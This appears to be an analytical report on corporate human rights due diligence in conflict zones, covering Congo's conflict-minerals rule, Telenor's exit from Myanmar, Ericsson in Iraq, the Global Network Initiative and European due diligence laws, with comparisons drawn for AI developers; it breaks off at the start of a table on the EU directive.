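A phone maker cannot inspect Congo's mines. *The Dodd-Frank Act's Persistent Effect on Violence* (Rockmore, Rudstein and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of mines at around 4,500. Many are remote, and some move several kilometres within months. More than a thousand manufacturers file reports at the other end of the supply chain. Between the mines and the manufacturers, nearly all the ore has to pass through smelters and refiners, which turn it into metal.

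The smelter is also the last place where 3T ore can be physically traced to its origin. The ore arrives mixed with other rock, which can help to identify where it came from, but smelting removes that rock, and tin from a militia's pit then looks like any other tin. In 2016 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, described the processing plants as "choke points". Industry programmes audit these plants, so a manufacturer can ask its suppliers to use only approved smelters instead of sending someone to each mine. Any industry with many users and few suppliers of an essential input, perhaps including AI, might have a similar choke point.

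The disclosures did at least reveal where the smelters were. *Supply Chain Due Diligence* (Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin, 2025) reports that the OECD and US authorities had publicly identified only about 180 smelters before the law. In the first years of reporting, companies named 1,041, 812 of them outside the United States and the European Union.

But an auditor at a smelter relies on records that someone else made at the mine. If those records are false, the smelter can pass an honest audit while processing conflict minerals. The US government doesn't routinely check the auditors either. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024) reports that GAO recommended in 2016 that the Commerce Department assess the accuracy of these audits, and that the department had not done so by February 2023. Gold is even harder to trace, because people can melt it almost anywhere and small, easily carried amounts are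 worth a lot.

### Leaving instead of checking

Many companies responded to section 1502 by avoiding the region altogether. This was over-compliance, meaning that they went further than the law required, because leaving was cheaper and safer for them than finding out which suppliers weren't financing armed groups.

Buyers could easily leave Congo because it supplied only about 15% of the world's coltan, the ore of tantalum, and a tiny share of the other three minerals (Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt, 2018, *More legislation, more violence?*). In 2011 two industry coalitions, whose members included Apple, HP, Microsoft and Nokia, announced they would stop buying from smelters that could not prove their minerals did not fund the conflict. The Malaysia Smelting Corporation, which had bought up to 80% of eastern Congo's tin, stopped buying from the country. Chinese buyers outside the law's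 reach kept buying at a very large discount.

Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin estimate that 3T exports from Congo and its neighbours fell by 76%, and prices at the mine by about 16%. Around a quarter of the lost trade moved to what they call legal havens, territories whose secrecy rules hide who trades what. These havens then exported more 3T minerals to countries where American firms had many suppliers. Some manufacturers may therefore have kept using the same minerals without knowing it, while Congolese miners earned less for them.

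Up to 16% of Congo's population depends on artisanal mining, so the boycott hurt far more people than it targeted. The economist Dominic Parker, with Jeremy Foltz and David Elsea, linked the boycott to more infant deaths in villages near the targeted mines. *Unintended consequences in the Democratic Republic of the Congo*, an eCALS article from Parker's university, describes the law's effects on violence and health.

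Some of the law's supporters accept that miners suffered but regard this as necessary to cut off the armed groups. That argument holds only if the armed groups grew weaker, which the evidence on violence does not support. Stoop and colleagues add that any later gains would have to be very large to make up for five years of harm.

Another reply is that checking was affordable. Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin put the cost of compliance at €30,000 to €70,000 a year per firm once its systems were running, which is little for a large manufacturer. The first years cost more, roughly $430,000 to $660,000 per firm on an SEC estimate. Companies also had to decide in 2010 and 2011, before much of a tracing system existed.

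Certification was supposed to bring buyers back. From 2011, an organisation of governments in the region ran a scheme in which inspectors could declare a mine conflict-free, allowing it to export legally. *Can Audits Shift the Battleground?* (Chang and Christensen, 2024) found that only about 2% of known gold mines in its sample got a first inspection each year. Government officials choose the mines and owners cannot volunteer, so a mine with no armed men nearby usually had no way to prove this to a buyer.

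Over-compliance may also outlast the rule that caused it. *The Impact of Dodd-Frank and the Huawei Shock* (2025), a study of the Congolese mineral trade, found that relaxing the American rule did not restore a flexible market. A few buyers remained dominant until 2019, when a surge in demand linked to the Chinese company Huawei pushed supply chains to diversify.

Under the Guiding Principles, a company should assess the harm its departure would cause before it leaves. Section 1502 required companies to report where their minerals came from and who was paid for them, and a company that stopped buying from the region had much less to report. The boycott is therefore strong evidence against requiring companies to investigate without also requiring them to consider the people left behind. It is only weak evidence against the full heightened process, which hardly anyone followed.

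### Did the violence fall?

Because violence in eastern Congo has many causes, most researchers compare territories whose mines the law was likely to affect with other territories, rather than simply counting violence before and after 2010. If violence in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law, any difference in how it changed after the law passed is the law's effect.

Parker and Vadheim (2017), in *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?*, used this method first, with 659 mines and data up to 2012. They found that the law increased looting and moved battles towards gold-mining areas. They explain this by treating an armed group as a "stationary bandit", which taxes the same mine every month and so has some reason to protect the miners and keep them working. When 3T sales collapsed, some groups turned to looting, and others fought over gold mines, whose output they could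 still smuggle.

Stoop and colleagues repeated the analysis with 2,282 mines in 70 territories, 27 of them in the targeted group, and extended it to the end of 2015. Their model is roughly:

chance of conflict = territory + month + β₁ × law + β₂ × (law × 3T mines) + β₃ × (law × gold mines) + other factors

The territory term accounts for lasting differences between territories, such as geography, and the month term accounts for events that affect the whole region, such as elections. The other factors include mineral prices, rainfall and recent fighting nearby. The three β terms measure what changed in targeted territories after July 2010 and how much the change depended on the kind of mine.

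After the law, the monthly chance of a battle in a targeted territory rose by 1.2 percentage points for every ten gold mines there. For the average targeted territory, which has about 47 gold mines, that is a rise of 5.6 points, or 44% of the pre-law chance of 12.7%. By the same calculation, looting rose by 51% and violence against civilians by 28%. In territories without gold mines, none of the three rose significantly, and there was weak evidence that looting fell as the number of 3T (tin, tantalum and tungsten) mines increased.

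These effects are large, but the law was not the only change in these territories. In September 2010 Congo's president, Joseph Kabila, banned artisanal mining for six months in three eastern provinces, which contain 22 of the 27 targeted territories. The early results therefore measure the law and the ban together. The rebel group M23 also captured the capital of North Kivu, one of the three provinces, in 2012, and a month term cannot control for a rebellion that mainly affected one group of territories. The link with gold mines is harder to explain by these events, and the effect lasted long after the ban ended. The method could also understate the harm if the law pushed fighting into the comparison territories.

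*Good Intentions Gone Bad?* (Bloem, 2023) addresses that problem by covering Congo and all its neighbouring countries. It found no evidence that conflict fell across the region. According to GAO's summary of the results, the law roughly doubled the probability of conflict within Congo up to 2016.

GAO ran its own analysis up to 2022 and reached the same broad conclusion. It found no reduction in violence in eastern Congo, a spread of violence around gold mines, and no effect in the neighbouring countries. The SEC disputed some of the findings and methods, and GAO made adjustments that did not materially change the results. Rockmore and colleagues, who work for the US government, published what appears to be the same analysis in more detail, so the two should count as one piece of evidence. They estimate that in targeted areas with an average number of gold mines, violent events became 69%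 more likely and battles 102% more likely. They found no consistent effect for 3T mines.

They also tested whether better reporting could explain the rise. A monitoring project that began in 2017 was the only source for 38% of the violent events recorded a year later. Excluding all events recorded only by this project made little difference. The result for battles was more fragile and disappeared when they allowed each territory its own long-term trend.

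The most favourable study is *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation* (Baik, Even-Tov, Han and colleagues, 2024), which found that conflict fell in territories with many 3T mines but rose in those with many gold mines. It also found less conflict in the mining regions of the covered countries relative to other regions. The study dates the start of the policy to 2014, when companies filed their first reports, and its data begin in 2010. Rockmore and colleagues object that buyers had already left by then, so the study has no true baseline. This objection seems right, and some of the improvement around 3T mines could be a recovery from the damage of the boycott.

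Chang and Christensen compared individual gold mines that inspectors had visited for certification with others in the same territory. Over three years, the chance of conflict within 10 kilometres of a certified mine fell by 8.4 percentage points, or 31%. But it rose by 1.9 points between 25 and 50 kilometres away and by 5.1 points between 50 and 75 kilometres away, which cancelled out the fall. They attribute this to armed groups moving their protection to certified mines, which sell their gold for more and are inspected every year, and leaving other places exposed. If so, some groups were still profiting from certified mines and had learned to avoid drawing attention.

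| Study | Comparison | Period | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parker and Vadheim | Targeted and other territories | 2004–2012 | More looting; battles moved towards gold |
| Stoop and colleagues | The same, with more mines | 2004–2015 | More violence around gold mines |
| Bloem | Congo and its neighbours | Up to 2016 | No reduction |
| Baik and colleagues | Territories before and after 2014 | 2010–2019 | Less conflict around 3T mines, more around gold |
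| Rockmore and colleagues, GAO | Targeted and other territories | 2004–2022 | No reduction; spread around gold mines |
| Chang and Christensen | Certified and uncertified gold mines | Three years after first visit | Conflict moved away from certified mines |

Researchers disagree most about whether the law increased violence. Chang and Christensen used newer data and found no significant change around gold mines when the law passed, while other studies found a rise. The evidence that the law reduced violence overall is much weaker and comes mainly from Baik and colleagues. These studies all concern the American law, and the European regulation took effect too late for them to provide much evidence about it.

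### Where the checks helped

GAO collected a good deal of evidence that the rule made some 3T mines safer, even though it did not end the war. The US State Department reported in 2017 that tracing schemes had led to reforms that reduced armed groups' presence around 3T sites, though conflict around gold mines had not decreased. A 2020 study found that households in areas with such schemes reported less interference by undisciplined soldiers and more visits from the state officials who oversee mining.

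The International Peace Information Service, a Belgian research group, found in a 2023 survey that armed groups, soldiers or criminal networks interfered at 35% of artisanal 3T sites and 55% of gold sites. The difference fits the view that tracing works better for 3T, though gold also attracts armed groups for other reasons. In an earlier survey cited by Chang and Christensen, armed groups were present at 10% of certified mines and 40% of uncertified ones. That comparison overstates the scheme's effect, because a mine cannot be certified if inspectors find that it funds an armed group.

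Some sites became safer because industrial companies took them over and brought in strong security. These takeovers may reduce fighting, but they can also leave artisanal miners without a living. The improvement in safety is due at least as much to the guards as to the due diligence paperwork.

Buyers changed too. Large manufacturers told GAO that they use their purchasing power to make suppliers cooperate, and some companies warn in their filings that they may drop a supplier linked to armed groups. Buyers also now have information they had little of before 2010. One tracing organisation logged 1,613 alleged incidents in a year across Congo, Rwanda and Burundi, and rated 159 as serious enough to require immediate attention and possibly a break with the supplier. In May 2024 an industry association warned smelters about armed groups' interference in supplies from Congo and Rwanda.

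Companies still know less about where their minerals come from than the number of reports suggests. GAO estimated from a sample of 100 filings in 2023 that 63% of companies had reached a preliminary view of the source, up from 49% in 2015. Of those that went on to full due diligence, 62% could not determine it.

### Smuggling and false papers

In its 2020 report, the United Nations Working Group wrote that the minerals trade was still full of smugglers and middlemen, with "much of the regulation ultimately being illusory".

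Later investigations support this. In 2022 the campaign group Global Witness reported that the most widely used tracing scheme had let minerals from unapproved mines, some occupied by armed groups, be tagged as coming from approved ones. UN investigators reported in December 2023 that due diligence for tin, tantalum and tungsten had collapsed in one territory of North Kivu. Six months later they found that armed groups, including M23, controlled the mineral trade there and that some of the output went to Rwanda.

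Most artisanal gold never entered the system. UN investigators found in 2019 that smugglers took most of it out through neighbouring countries, usually to Dubai. Legal export cost between 12% and 19% of the gold's value by one 2021 estimate, so traders had a strong reason to smuggle it. Much of this gold ends up as jewellery in the Middle East and Asia, beyond the reach of the American rule.

"Illusory" is too strong for the 3T mines that did become safer, but it is fair for gold and for any place where an armed group controls the area, since nobody there can refuse a false tag. Even a perfect tracing system would have left the armed groups with other income, because they also tax crops, households and roads, and sell charcoal and timber. UN investigators reported in 2022 that M23 was making about $27,000 a month at one border crossing by taxing people who left on foot with goods.

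### The rules in 2026

Section 1502 is still law, but nobody enforces its central duty, due diligence. In 2017 SEC staff said they would not recommend action against companies that left the due diligence part out of their reports. Mondaq's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026*, a note for companies, confirms that this position held for the 2026 filings, although companies must still file the basic form. The number of companies filing fell from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022 and then rose slightly. Industry sources told GAO that some companies may have stopped filing because they saw little risk of punishment.

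Even the basic form may not last. The U.S. House of Representatives' *119 HR 7085 RH* (2026), a bill to repeal the disclosures, came out of committee in March. In June the House Financial Services Committee (2026) asked the president to consider ending the requirements, or at least to revise or waive them. It cited the Washington Accords, the U.S.-brokered peace deal between Congo and Rwanda, and called the rule ineffective and a threat to American strategic interests.

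The deal followed a serious escalation of the war, in which M23 captured eastern Congo's two largest cities, Goma and Bukavu, in early 2025. By March, the fighting had killed thousands of people that year, according to *Mineral Trade Did Not Cause Conflict in the Congo* (2025), a RealClearWorld opinion article critical of the law. Rwanda's support for M23, ethnic tension and a weak Congolese state all drive the war, and disclosure requirements could not have removed these causes.

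Most of the research supports the committee's view that the rule is ineffective against violence. The case for repeal is weaker, because the worst harm to miners came from the boycott of the early 2010s, and the Huawei study suggests that dropping a rule does not by itself bring buyers back. Repeal would also end the filings in which companies name their smelters, which are among the few things the law clearly achieved.

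## What did it change for telecoms companies?

Telecoms companies face choices much closer to an AI developer's than mining companies do. A government can use a phone network to find a dissident, which it can't do with tin, because the network records whom customers call and roughly where they are. The government can also order the operator, which depends on it for a licence, to block websites or shut the network down. When the operator leaves the country, its customers' records usually stay behind.

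An AI developer may also hold sensitive records of what its users do, and some of its customers are governments that could misuse its product. Unlike a telecoms company, however, a developer can often serve a country from computers abroad, out of reach of the local police.

The main test case is Telenor, a Norwegian company that ran a mobile network in Myanmar from 2014 to 2022. It took the process more seriously than most, and Telenor (2023) maintains that it carried out enhanced due diligence from when it entered the country. After the army seized power in 2021, Telenor refused to switch on live interception of its customers' calls. But it gave the junta customers' records whenever it asked, and then sold the network, including the records and the interception equipment, to a buyer whose local partner had close ties to the junta.

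### Before the coup

Telenor won its licence in 2013, two years after Myanmar's generals began to share power with civilians. Ooredoo, a Qatari company, won the other licence open to foreign firms. *Telenor and Ooredoo enter Myanmar*, a commentary from the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), argued that the two companies could help the country's transition to democracy. Telenor (2013) wrote to the campaign group Human Rights Watch that its policies already included human rights due diligence as the UN Guiding Principles describe it.

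Telenor commissioned several outside assessments before it invested in Myanmar. One came from BSR, the consultancy that later co-published the conflict toolkit for technology companies. In a letter defending its conduct, Telenor (2025) quotes BSR's conclusion that the country was "on a positive trajectory towards increasing economic and political reform".

The early checks correctly identified interception as a serious risk. Interception equipment gives the authorities live access to calls, messages and locations. Myanmar's government promised during the bidding to introduce legal safeguards, such as court orders, and Telenor entered the market on that understanding. The government never introduced them, so Telenor refused to activate the system. But it did buy, install and test the equipment and leave it "ready for use", according to the Norwegian National Contact Point's *Final Statement*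 (2025), the most detailed public account of the case.

Telenor probably had the most leverage before it bid, when the government was still looking for foreign investors, but it accepted a promise instead of insisting on a law. Once it had built a network across the country, it had far more to lose by leaving.

Telenor's assessments also failed to address the risks to the Rohingya, the persecuted Muslim minority, as the Norwegian National Contact Point had found in an earlier case. The assessments never considered a return to full military rule, even after the army's ethnic cleansing of the Rohingya in 2017 had shown that it was still able and willing to commit atrocities. Telenor also had no plan for leaving Myanmar.

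The signs grew stronger as the coup approached. In January 2021 the consultancy Article One told Telenor that official demands had become broader, more frequent and more severe over the previous year. The number of requests for customers' past records had been rising for years:

| Year | Requests for past records | Share Telenor met |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 9 | Not published |
| 2018 | 64 | Not published |
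| 2019 | 70 | 86% |
| 2020 | 97 | 94% |
| 2021 | 153 | 96% |

One request can cover many customers. Telenor was still considering Article One's recommendations when the army took over.

### After the coup

On 1 February 2021, armed soldiers forced their way into Telenor's data centres. The company set up a crisis committee, which found that the earlier risk assessments "had limited relevance", Telenor later said. In early March the committee decided that its four priorities were to keep staff safe, keep the network available to customers, be as open as possible about the military's orders, and safeguard the operations, but it did not list protecting customers from the military as a priority.

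Openness did not last long. Telenor published each order it received until 14 February, when it learned that further disclosure could endanger its staff.

Telenor refused to activate interception for as long as it stayed in Myanmar, even though the junta set a deadline and stopped key foreign staff from leaving the country. This is the clearest example of due diligence changing what the company did, and the refusal may have protected many people for more than a year.

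By contrast, Telenor has admitted that it never refused the junta's requests for past records, according to Hasselgård and Nordahl's 2026 report for the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, *Telenor anker i Myanmar-saken. Hyklersk, mener saksøkerne*. The company handed over names, addresses, identity numbers, call logs and last known locations. NRK has reported that the requests covered about 1,300 customers. Telenor also blocked websites and social media. NRK has internal documents showing that Telenor knew it was putting customers' lives in danger.

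One of them was Phyo Zeya Thaw, a former member of parliament who had joined the resistance. The authorities imprisoned him a few weeks after Telenor gave them his records, and later hanged him. Nobody has established that the records led them to him. The Norwegian National Contact Point, which did not examine individual cases, thought Telenor's data had probably been "part of a puzzle", because the junta could also get data from many other companies.

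Telenor held firm on interception after the coup in Myanmar because it had decided years earlier not to activate it without safeguards, and because Norwegian and EU sanctions had covered the equipment since 2018. It did not hold firm on records, for which it had a manual that told staff to refer unusual or dangerous requests upwards, as far as the chief executive. At this one company, a fixed rule backed by law worked better than a procedure for judging each case. Even the fixed rule had limits, since Telenor concedes in its published lessons from Myanmar that it would probably have turned the equipment on if the military had threatened its employees.

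Telenor says in its defence that its employees faced prison, torture or death if they disobeyed. It told local staff not to oppose an order if they felt in danger, and argues that no employer may give instructions that put its workers' lives at risk. This defence is strong for an engineer facing armed soldiers, but weaker for the company as a whole over nearly 14 months. The National Contact Point accepted that the threats were grave but thought it unlikely that they ruled out helping customers "in all circumstances and at all times". It found no evidence that Telenor had tried to reduce the harm from sharing records, or had asked the people at risk how it might do so.

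That finding is based on an incomplete record. Telenor withheld many of its risk assessments, citing danger to its staff and sources, and the contact point would accept only evidence that it could also show to the complainants.

### Choosing how to leave

Telenor decided that it could not stay without activating interception. It considered three ways out:

- **Give up the licence.** Telenor thought the military would refuse, leaving the company stuck.
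- **Abandon the network.** Customers would have lost their connection and workers their income, and the military might have punished the staff.
- **Sell the business.** This would keep the network running and the staff employed, and it was the only option under which Telenor could get guarantees that its foreign employees could leave.

In July 2021 Telenor announced a sale to M1 Group, a Lebanese investment company, for $105 million. Telenor lost heavily on the deal and notes that the business's bank accounts in Myanmar held more cash than M1 paid. Greed therefore does not explain why it chose to sell. But activists feared that the new owner would do nothing to protect customers. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Telenor's exit from Myanmar* reported that M1's executive director had called their concerns "completely irrelevant".

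Telenor had argued that a sale to M1 would preserve an operator independent of the military. News emerged in November 2021 that the junta would require a local majority owner. The eventual choice was Shwe Byain Phyu. *Telenor's Exit from Myanmar* (Tønnesson, 2022) describes it as a group known mainly for trading petroleum. The group was also known for its close ties to the junta.

Telenor ran an integrity check on the group but did not change its plans. It reasoned that any owner would have to obey the same orders, so the sale did not alter the risk to customers' privacy. The Norwegian National Contact Point replied that an owner close to the junta would probably help it more actively and have no interest in protecting customers. The Contact Point's argument is better, because Telenor had kept interception switched off under the same junta, which showed that the owner mattered.

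The new partner should have prompted a new assessment of the sale. Telenor updated a human rights assessment that month, but it covered abandonment and insolvency. The company says it also assessed the sale but cannot safely publish the documents.

The contract with M1 included no human rights conditions. Telenor gave M1 a presentation on responsible business, and M1 expressed a general ambition to continue the work. The National Contact Point concluded that Telenor should at least have required specific policies. Such terms might have helped slightly, but they would have done little to restrain a majority owner that had not signed them and could count on the junta's support.

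In early March 2022, two barristers recommended suspending the sale to allow proper checks, according to *Norway and Telenor could be legally liable for human rights abuses* (Wilde-Ramsing, 2022). The sale closed three weeks later.

### The data left behind

The sale gave the new owners Telenor's customer records. These showed who had called whom and which masts a customer's phone had connected to, but did not include the content of calls or messages.

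Many activists had urged Telenor to delete the records before the sale. Telenor gives several reasons for refusing. Some of the data sat on physical media in an area under martial law, where employees caught destroying it could have faced execution without trial. Deleting the records would have taken a long time, the military would probably have noticed, and someone might have recovered the data anyway. The buyer also needed some of the records to run the network.

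These reasons are persuasive for the period after the coup. Telenor adds that customers would have been no safer if it had abandoned the network, because they would have moved to operators subject to the same orders. That is true of their future calls, but it does not address the years of records already stored.

Telenor had a better opportunity to protect its customers before 2021. The Norwegian National Contact Point suggests that Telenor could have looked for ways to store less data and taught customers how the authorities might misuse their records. Telenor points to its digital skills training, but the contact point found that the training was general and did not address surveillance. According to the complainants, many customers still do not know what data Telenor held about them, so they cannot judge how much danger they are in.

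The interception equipment went with the business too, so Telenor's refusal had protected customers only while it owned the system. A study that Telenor funded as part of the complaint process advised people in 2024 to assume that live interception was probably active on all four of Myanmar's mobile networks.

The dispute over the records now involves the Norwegian state. Digi.no's *Telenor-kunde fra Myanmar klager Norge inn for Esa* (2026) reports that a customer has complained to the EFTA Surveillance Authority, which monitors whether Norway follows European rules. He argues that Norway failed to protect his personal data when Telenor sold the business.

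### Would staying have been better?

Customers got some benefit from having the network owned by a company that opposed live interception and was exposed to public pressure in Norway. They lost that benefit when the company sold the network instead of staying.

But Telenor probably could not have held out much longer. The junta had given every operator a standing order to activate interception, and it could arrest Telenor's staff. Obeying would have breached sanctions. Telenor admitted that a direct threat to employees would probably have made it comply. If it had stayed and activated the system, the junta would have had the same surveillance under a more respectable owner.

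The decision to leave was therefore defensible. The case against Telenor is that, in leaving, it did not warn the customers most at risk, consult the people affected or properly reconsider the sale when the majority owner changed. A delay would probably not have produced a better buyer, because few companies wanted to enter Myanmar and the junta could veto any deal.

### The complaint and the courts

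In July 2021 the Dutch research group SOMO complained on behalf of 474 organisations in Myanmar to Norway's National Contact Point, a government office that hears complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. Telenor agreed to mediation but asked to postpone it until its staff were safe. In December 2021 the complainants asked for an assurance that Telenor would not transfer any user data while the case was open. Mediation began in June 2022, after Telenor had transferred the data.

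The talks produced the study of surveillance risks and an agreement to explore a fund for people in danger because of their digital records. The complainants wanted Telenor to contribute $180 million, or $10 for each of its 18 million former customers, to pay for things such as secure communications and emergency grants. Telenor thought the fund should only raise awareness of digital risks. The last session, planned for 2024, did not take place.

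The Norwegian National Contact Point issued its findings in December 2025, more than four years after the complaint. It acknowledged that Telenor had identified serious risks and reduced some of them. But it found that the company's due diligence had not matched the severity and likelihood of the harm, and that always putting employees first was not in line with the OECD guidelines. It recommended that Telenor help design and pay for the fund. SOMO's *Telenor failed to respect human rights in Myanmar sale* overstates the decision by presenting it as confirming that Telenor failed to conduct human rights due diligence, when the finding was that Telenor had conducted it inadequately.

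In its reply, Telenor (2025) rejected the criticism of its efforts to protect staff. It also argued that, until 2022 or 2023, international standards did not formally call for companies to plan an exit before entry. This is a fair defence of its decisions in 2013, but it is less convincing for the months before the coup, because the UN Working Group had advised companies in 2020 to plan their departure from conflict zones in advance.

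Telenor may face heavier consequences in court. In April 2026 the Justice and Accountability Initiative, a Swedish non-profit, brought a class action on behalf of at least 1,253 customers whose data Telenor had allegedly shared. Hasselgård and Nordahl report that Phyo Zeya Thaw's widow, Thazin Nyunt Aung, is leading the claim. The suit seeks about €9,000 per customer, according to Digi.no's *Myanmar-saken*. A Norwegian district court allowed the case to proceed in September, and Telenor appealed.

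Two days before that ruling, police searched Telenor's headquarters. They suspect the company of aiding crimes against humanity by giving customers' records to the junta. The Straits Times' *Norway police investigate Telenor over suspected crimes against humanity in Myanmar* (2026) reported that the security service is also investigating whether Telenor broke sanctions by transferring the interception equipment without the foreign ministry's permission. The service had earlier seen no basis for a sanctions investigation, but Norway's top prosecutor sent the case back.

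Telenor is formally a suspect, a status that in Norway comes well before any indictment. The police have not named any individuals as suspects. A legal scholar interviewed in *Tror etterforskningen av Telenor Myanmar kan ta flere år* (Seglsten, 2026) expects the investigation to take years. Flamman's *Telenor lämnade Myanmar* reported that the investigation was still under way in late November 2026 and that an attempt to settle with the customers had failed.

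### Ericsson in Iraq

Telenor did not plan for the crisis. At Ericsson, the Swedish network equipment maker, a manager recommended stopping work when the crisis came, but more senior people overruled the manager.

Islamic State captured Mosul in June 2014, while Ericsson was working on mobile networks in Iraq. In 2022, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published *The Ericsson List*, based on a leaked internal company report. According to the leaked report, a company lawyer proposed suspending the work, but senior regional managers thought this premature and feared for the business. Militants then kidnapped a contractor's employee working on an Ericsson project.

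Ericsson's investigation covered 2011 to 2019 and began after staff noticed unusual expense claims. The company described the results in February 2022, shortly before the journalists published. It had found cash payments through suppliers, a donation with no clear beneficiary, and payments to intermediaries. Contractors had also used alternative transport routes to avoid Iraqi customs when Islamic State controlled some of the roads. The investigators could not determine who ultimately received the money. They did not find that any employee had been directly involved in financing terrorism.

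Several employees left the company as a result, but the public learned little until the leak. The legal consequences came mainly from an older bribery case. In 2019 Ericsson had agreed to pay American authorities more than $1 billion over corruption in other countries and promised to disclose further evidence of wrongdoing. The US Justice Department decided that Ericsson had broken the agreement, partly by failing to report promptly what it knew about Iraq. In 2023 Ericsson pleaded guilty to the original charges and paid about $206 million more.

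A conflict analysis would have identified the roads as a problem, since a company that moves goods through territory held by an armed group will probably end up paying that group. But more analysis would not have helped much if managers who wanted to keep the contract could still overrule it. Ericsson also paid its penalty for breaking its promise to prosecutors, not for failing to study the conflict. Companies that look only at the penalty would learn to disclose more to the authorities, which is useful but does less for people living under an armed group.

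### The Global Network Initiative

The main voluntary scheme for such cases is the Global Network Initiative (GNI), which technology companies, human rights groups, investors and academics founded in 2008. Telenor joined in 2017.

GNI's principles cover freedom of expression and privacy, and its guidelines set out how members should handle government demands. A member should ask for the demand in writing, with its legal basis, and interpret it as narrowly as the law permits. If the demand looks unlawful or abusive, the member should try to get it changed, or consider challenging it in court or asking other governments and human rights groups for help. It should tell users about such demands where the law allows. Members should also assess the risks of collecting and storing personal data in each country, which is directly relevant to the problem Telenor faced when it left.

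These steps work best where officials care about legality. A junta that rewrites the law and threatens to kill employees can put its orders in writing and remain just as dangerous.

Independent assessors periodically check how each member company applies the principles. The company picks its assessor from a GNI-approved list. The assessor reviews the company's policies, interviews staff, and studies real cases, such as a request for user data or an order to block a website. GNI's board, which includes representatives of all four founding groups, then discusses the confidential report and decides whether the company is making "good-faith efforts" to apply the principles, with improvement over time. The public gets a summary with selected, often anonymous, examples.

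In 2020 GNI published the results for 11 companies, including Telenor, and all of them passed. Less than a year later, the coup showed that Telenor had no exit plan. GNI's board may still have been right that Telenor was acting in good faith, but a test of good faith does not show whether a company is ready for a crisis.

Amnesty International took part in the early talks but declined to join the scheme because it considered the principles too weak. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, left in 2013, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, because it no longer believed that companies under secrecy orders could speak frankly to other members about their own systems. Companies may also withhold information from assessors if it is secret by law or legally privileged, so the most dangerous government demands are often the ones assessors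 are least likely to see.

GNI gives human rights groups on its board more access than most outsiders get. But its toughest sanction is expulsion, and customers cannot use the assessments to find out how a company treated their data.

### How often technology companies answer

Membership in such schemes is at least associated with more openness. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Accusations and actions* measured how often technology companies replied when the centre asked them to respond to public allegations of abuse. Between 2013 and 2023, the centre sent more than 700 requests to over 300 companies and received replies to 48%. The response rate fell from 57% in 2018 to 40% in 2023.

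About 30% of the requests concerned conflict zones, and companies answered only 43% of those, which implies that they answered about half of the rest. The gap is modest, but companies are supposed to explain more where the risk of severe harm is higher. Some may have stayed silent to protect their staff, as Telenor did, though the centre found that technology companies were largely failing to show any public sign of heightened due diligence.

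GNI members answered 60% of the requests they received, compared with 37% for companies that belonged to neither GNI nor the UN Global Compact. Companies that already employ people to deal with human rights are more likely both to join and to reply, so the gap doesn't show that joining makes a company more open. A reply may also be just a denial. The response rate measures whether companies talk to their critics, which is the easiest part of due diligence to observe from outside but a poor guide to whether anyone is safer.

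### What has to happen before a crisis

Before the coup, Telenor could have stored less data, warned customers, built confidential contacts with activists, and agreed with other operators on how to respond to abusive orders. These were its most useful options, but by the morning of the coup each was either dangerous or too late. The complainants proposed a stricter rule in *Complainants answers to final questions from NCP 31 Jan 2025* (2025), under which an outside expert would study how a company's departure could affect people, including who would gain access to personal data, and the company would publish whatever is not legally privileged.

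Such a study would have cost Telenor little compared with a national network. It only had to cover what would happen to the records and the equipment if the company lost control of them, which it could have done without predicting the coup.

Leverage also depends on what each side can do to the other. Telenor's employees, licence and network were all within the junta's reach, so the junta had more leverage over Telenor than Telenor had over it. A developer that serves a country from abroad is in a stronger position because it can refuse an order without endangering local staff and end access without selling anything to a new owner. It would give up part of that advantage by opening an office or a data centre there.

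The advantage also shrinks if the developer installs a model on a government's own computers. The model may then keep working after the relationship ends, much as the interception equipment did after Telenor left. A developer would need to settle before installation whether it can disable the model, who holds the records of its use, and what happens to both if a different government takes over.

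## Who can force a company to do it?

Almost nobody can yet order a company to carry out heightened due diligence before a sale. A European Union law could require it of very large companies, but the duties start in July 2029 and mostly exclude what customers do with a product. Prosecutors have had more effect on companies in war zones, but they act years after the event and charge companies with helping to commit crimes, not with failing to do due diligence. National Contact Points, investors and export credit agencies can put pressure on companies but cannot compel them.

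A rule can require a company to follow a process, disclose information, or avoid harm. Process is the easiest to check, because an official can ask for the files. Disclosure leaves the checking to investors and campaigners, as the American minerals rule did. A rule against harm comes closest to what affected people need, but someone has to prove what happened in a war and how far the company was responsible. Due diligence statutes mostly require a process, with some disclosure, while criminal law and suits for damages deal with harm.

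### National due diligence laws

France, Germany and Norway each passed a general due diligence law before the EU did.

| Law | Companies covered | Who can start a case | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| French vigilance law (2017) | At least 5,000 employees in France, or 10,000 worldwide | Anyone with a legal interest, including unions and campaign groups | Court order backed by a penalty for delay; damages if the failure caused harm |
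| German supply chain act (2021) | At least 1,000 employees in Germany | A federal office, on its own initiative or after a complaint from someone affected | Fines of up to 2% of turnover for the largest firms; exclusion from public contracts |
| Norwegian Transparency Act (2021) | Larger companies, including many with about 50 staff | The consumer authority; anyone may ask a company for information | Orders and fines |

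Under the French law, a company must publish and carry out a plan for preventing serious abuse by its subsidiaries, contractors and suppliers. A campaign group can give the company formal notice and, after three months, ask a judge to order it to comply. La Poste, the French postal service, was the first company to lose such a case on its merits. A Paris court ordered it to improve its assessment of risks in December 2023, more than six years after the law passed, and the case did not involve war. Victims can also sue for damages, but they must prove that the company's failure caused their injury, and the company usually holds the documents that would prove this.

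The German act concentrates on suppliers, so it offers little help against a software firm that sells to an abusive army. In September 2025 the German government proposed dropping the duty to report and fining only serious breaches.

Norway's act relies most on disclosure. Anyone can write to a company and ask how it handles a risk, and the company normally has three weeks to answer. The act took effect in July 2022, about three months after Telenor sold its network in Myanmar.

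None of these laws sets out a separate procedure for conflict zones. A company could satisfy them with an ordinary assessment that doesn't cover how its business affects the fighting.

### The EU directive

The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024 was meant to replace this patchwork with one standard. Business groups and several governments objected to the cost, and the EU cut the directive back before any company had to comply. The amending law, known as the Omnibus, dates from February 2026 and took effect on 18 March, according to DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive* (2026).

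| | As adopted in 2024 | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
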